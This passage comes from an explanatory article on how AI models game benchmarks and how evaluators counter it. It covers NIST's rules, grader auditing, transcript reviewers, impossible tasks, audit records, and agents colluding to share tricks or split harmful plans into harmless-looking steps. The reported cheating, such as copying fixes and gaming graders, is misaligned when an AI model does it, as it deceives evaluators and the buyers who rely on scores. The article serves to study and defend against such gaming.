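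NIST found that its own rules had been unclear. It had told models not to look up additional information about a software weakness they were meant to attack, although it considered downloading the program's source code reasonable. The new rule allows the source code but forbids published analyses of the weakness. Under another new rule, an attack that doesn't use that weakness will count as a failure. Clear instructions reduce cheating but don't end it, as Kouremetis found, so NIST recommends enforcing them too. Otherwise, models that follow the rules are at a disadvantage.

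### Auditing a shared benchmark

Benchmark makers can look for flaws before any model takes the test. Wang and colleagues turned their auditing program into a repair tool that repeatedly attacks the grader and fixes the flaws each attack exposes, using a separate part for each job. On four benchmarks with a sound basic design, this cut the share of tasks the program could game from nearly 100% to under 10%. On two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, no gameable tasks remained after three rounds.

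That means only that the program found no more exploits, and others may remain. If one AI model both attacks and repairs the grader, it may overlook the same flaw in both roles. Wang and colleagues also offer benchmark designers a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions covering the eight kinds of flaw they identified.

Changing a test to prevent cheating can also rule out legitimate ways of working. NIST now runs its coding tests without internet access, but in its hacking tests it lets agents install software and visit approved sites, since human experts do this too. A stricter ban would prevent more cheating, but the tests might then underestimate what a model could do in practice.

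New models may find tricks that the maker missed, so evaluators also read transcripts of each run. NIST uses several AI reviewers for this. NIST started with reviewers that flagged too much, because people can dismiss a false alarm but will probably never see a case that no reviewer flagged. The reviewers became more reliable when NIST gave them each task's intended solution and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating.

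Impossible tasks, like those in Vaid's experiments, can be another check. NIST describes how researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that some leading models cheated in most cases. Such tasks are easy to grade, though models may recognise them as tests.

Publishing transcripts lets outsiders find what the evaluators missed. The SWE-bench project keeps public logs of the runs behind its ranking. After users discovered that agents were copying fixes from project histories, others could use the logs to measure how much this had affected the results. For hidden tests, where full transcripts would reveal the tasks, NIST suggests publishing a representative sample.

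Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every published score to come with an audit record. The record would cover how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, any unstated requirements, and the precautions against leaks. It would also give a separate score for any subset of tasks that is more trustworthy than the rest.

The separate score can change which model a buyer should choose. Suppose 30 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are broken. One model passes 56 of the 70 sound tasks and 24 of the broken ones, for a total of 80%. Another passes 63 sound tasks and 9 broken ones, for a total of 72%. On the sound tasks alone, the second model leads by 90% to 80%.

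That proportion of broken tasks is realistic. When OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. In July 2026 it audited the replacement's public tasks, found that about 30% were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Ganhotra complains that OpenAI didn't publish which tasks failed the audit, so nobody else could recalculate the scores. Outsiders know even less about the internal benchmarks that developers now include in their announcements.

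OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro only after their problems had become serious. Announcing a retirement date at launch would make gaming less worthwhile from the start. Suppose a trick takes 6 units of effort to develop and brings 1 unit of benefit for each month the benchmark is in use. The net benefit would be 12 over the 18 months between the release and retirement of SWE-bench Verified, but −1 over the five months for which OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro. Real skill would keep its value because developers can use it on the next benchmark, but so would a general trick, such as searching for published answers. A fixed date would also retire sound benchmarks.

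### Rivals, colluding partners and who pays

Most of these measures work better against rivals than against partners who collude:

| Measure | Against rivals | Against colluding partners | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher pass mark | Works if gaming costs everyone about the same | Weak, because partners share cheap tricks | Honest people near the mark |
| Repairing a flaw | Works for that flaw | Works equally well | Benchmark maker |
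| Several different checks | Works if they miss different cases | Needs a check that covers the whole group | Scorer, and honest parties wrongly flagged |
| Paying for reports of impossible tasks | Works if the scorer investigates enough reports | Partners can support each other's false reports | Scorer |
| Published audit record | Works well, because rivals want to find faults | Weak unless outsiders read it | Whoever runs and publishes the audit |
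| Early retirement date | Reduces the return on a trick | Weaker, because partners split the cost | Makers of new benchmarks |

For example, four partners who split the cost of the trick that costs 6 would pay 1.5 each. If all of them can use it, each gains 3.5 over five months, even though a developer paying the full cost alone would have made a loss.

When a team shares a reward earned by gaming, the scorer also has to withdraw it from every member. Suppose a fake adds 0.2 to a team score that all four agents receive. If the scorer withdraws the 0.2 only from the agent responsible, the other three still gain 0.6 in total. Correcting the team score removes the whole gain. Penalising the whole team would go further, but would also hurt members who knew nothing about the fake.

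Checking agents one at a time may miss gaming that involves several of them. Hochberg points out that agents can divide a harmful plan into steps that each look harmless, so somebody has to examine the agents' combined work. That reviewer, whether a person or a program, should not share the team's reward, because catching the team gaming its score would then lower the reviewer's own score.

Developers can still get around rules that assume everyone enters at once. Hays and colleagues identify this weakness in You-Rank-We-Rank, their remedy for developers who enter several copies of a model. In a live ranking, a developer could enter one copy, see its score, then add another and rank it above the first, repeating this until a copy scored well by chance. A site could prevent this by fixing all entries before voting starts, but it would then have to delay new models.

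Paying for audits is also a problem. The maker of a benchmark pays to repair it, while every developer and buyer benefits, including those who contributed nothing. A developer that audits its own models also risks delays and lost revenue if it finds a problem. OpenAI paused training after the July incident, at a cost it called significant, but no rule required it to.

Hochberg therefore proposes that developers report incidents and near misses to an independent body. They would say what they changed, whether they removed the cause, and whether a separate check had confirmed the result. Aviation has a similar system for near misses. The reports would have to leave out details that could help future models evade the checks. No existing body seems to have both the access and the authority to collect such reports from every developer, so Hochberg expects this would probably require new regulation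 or wider powers for an existing regulator.
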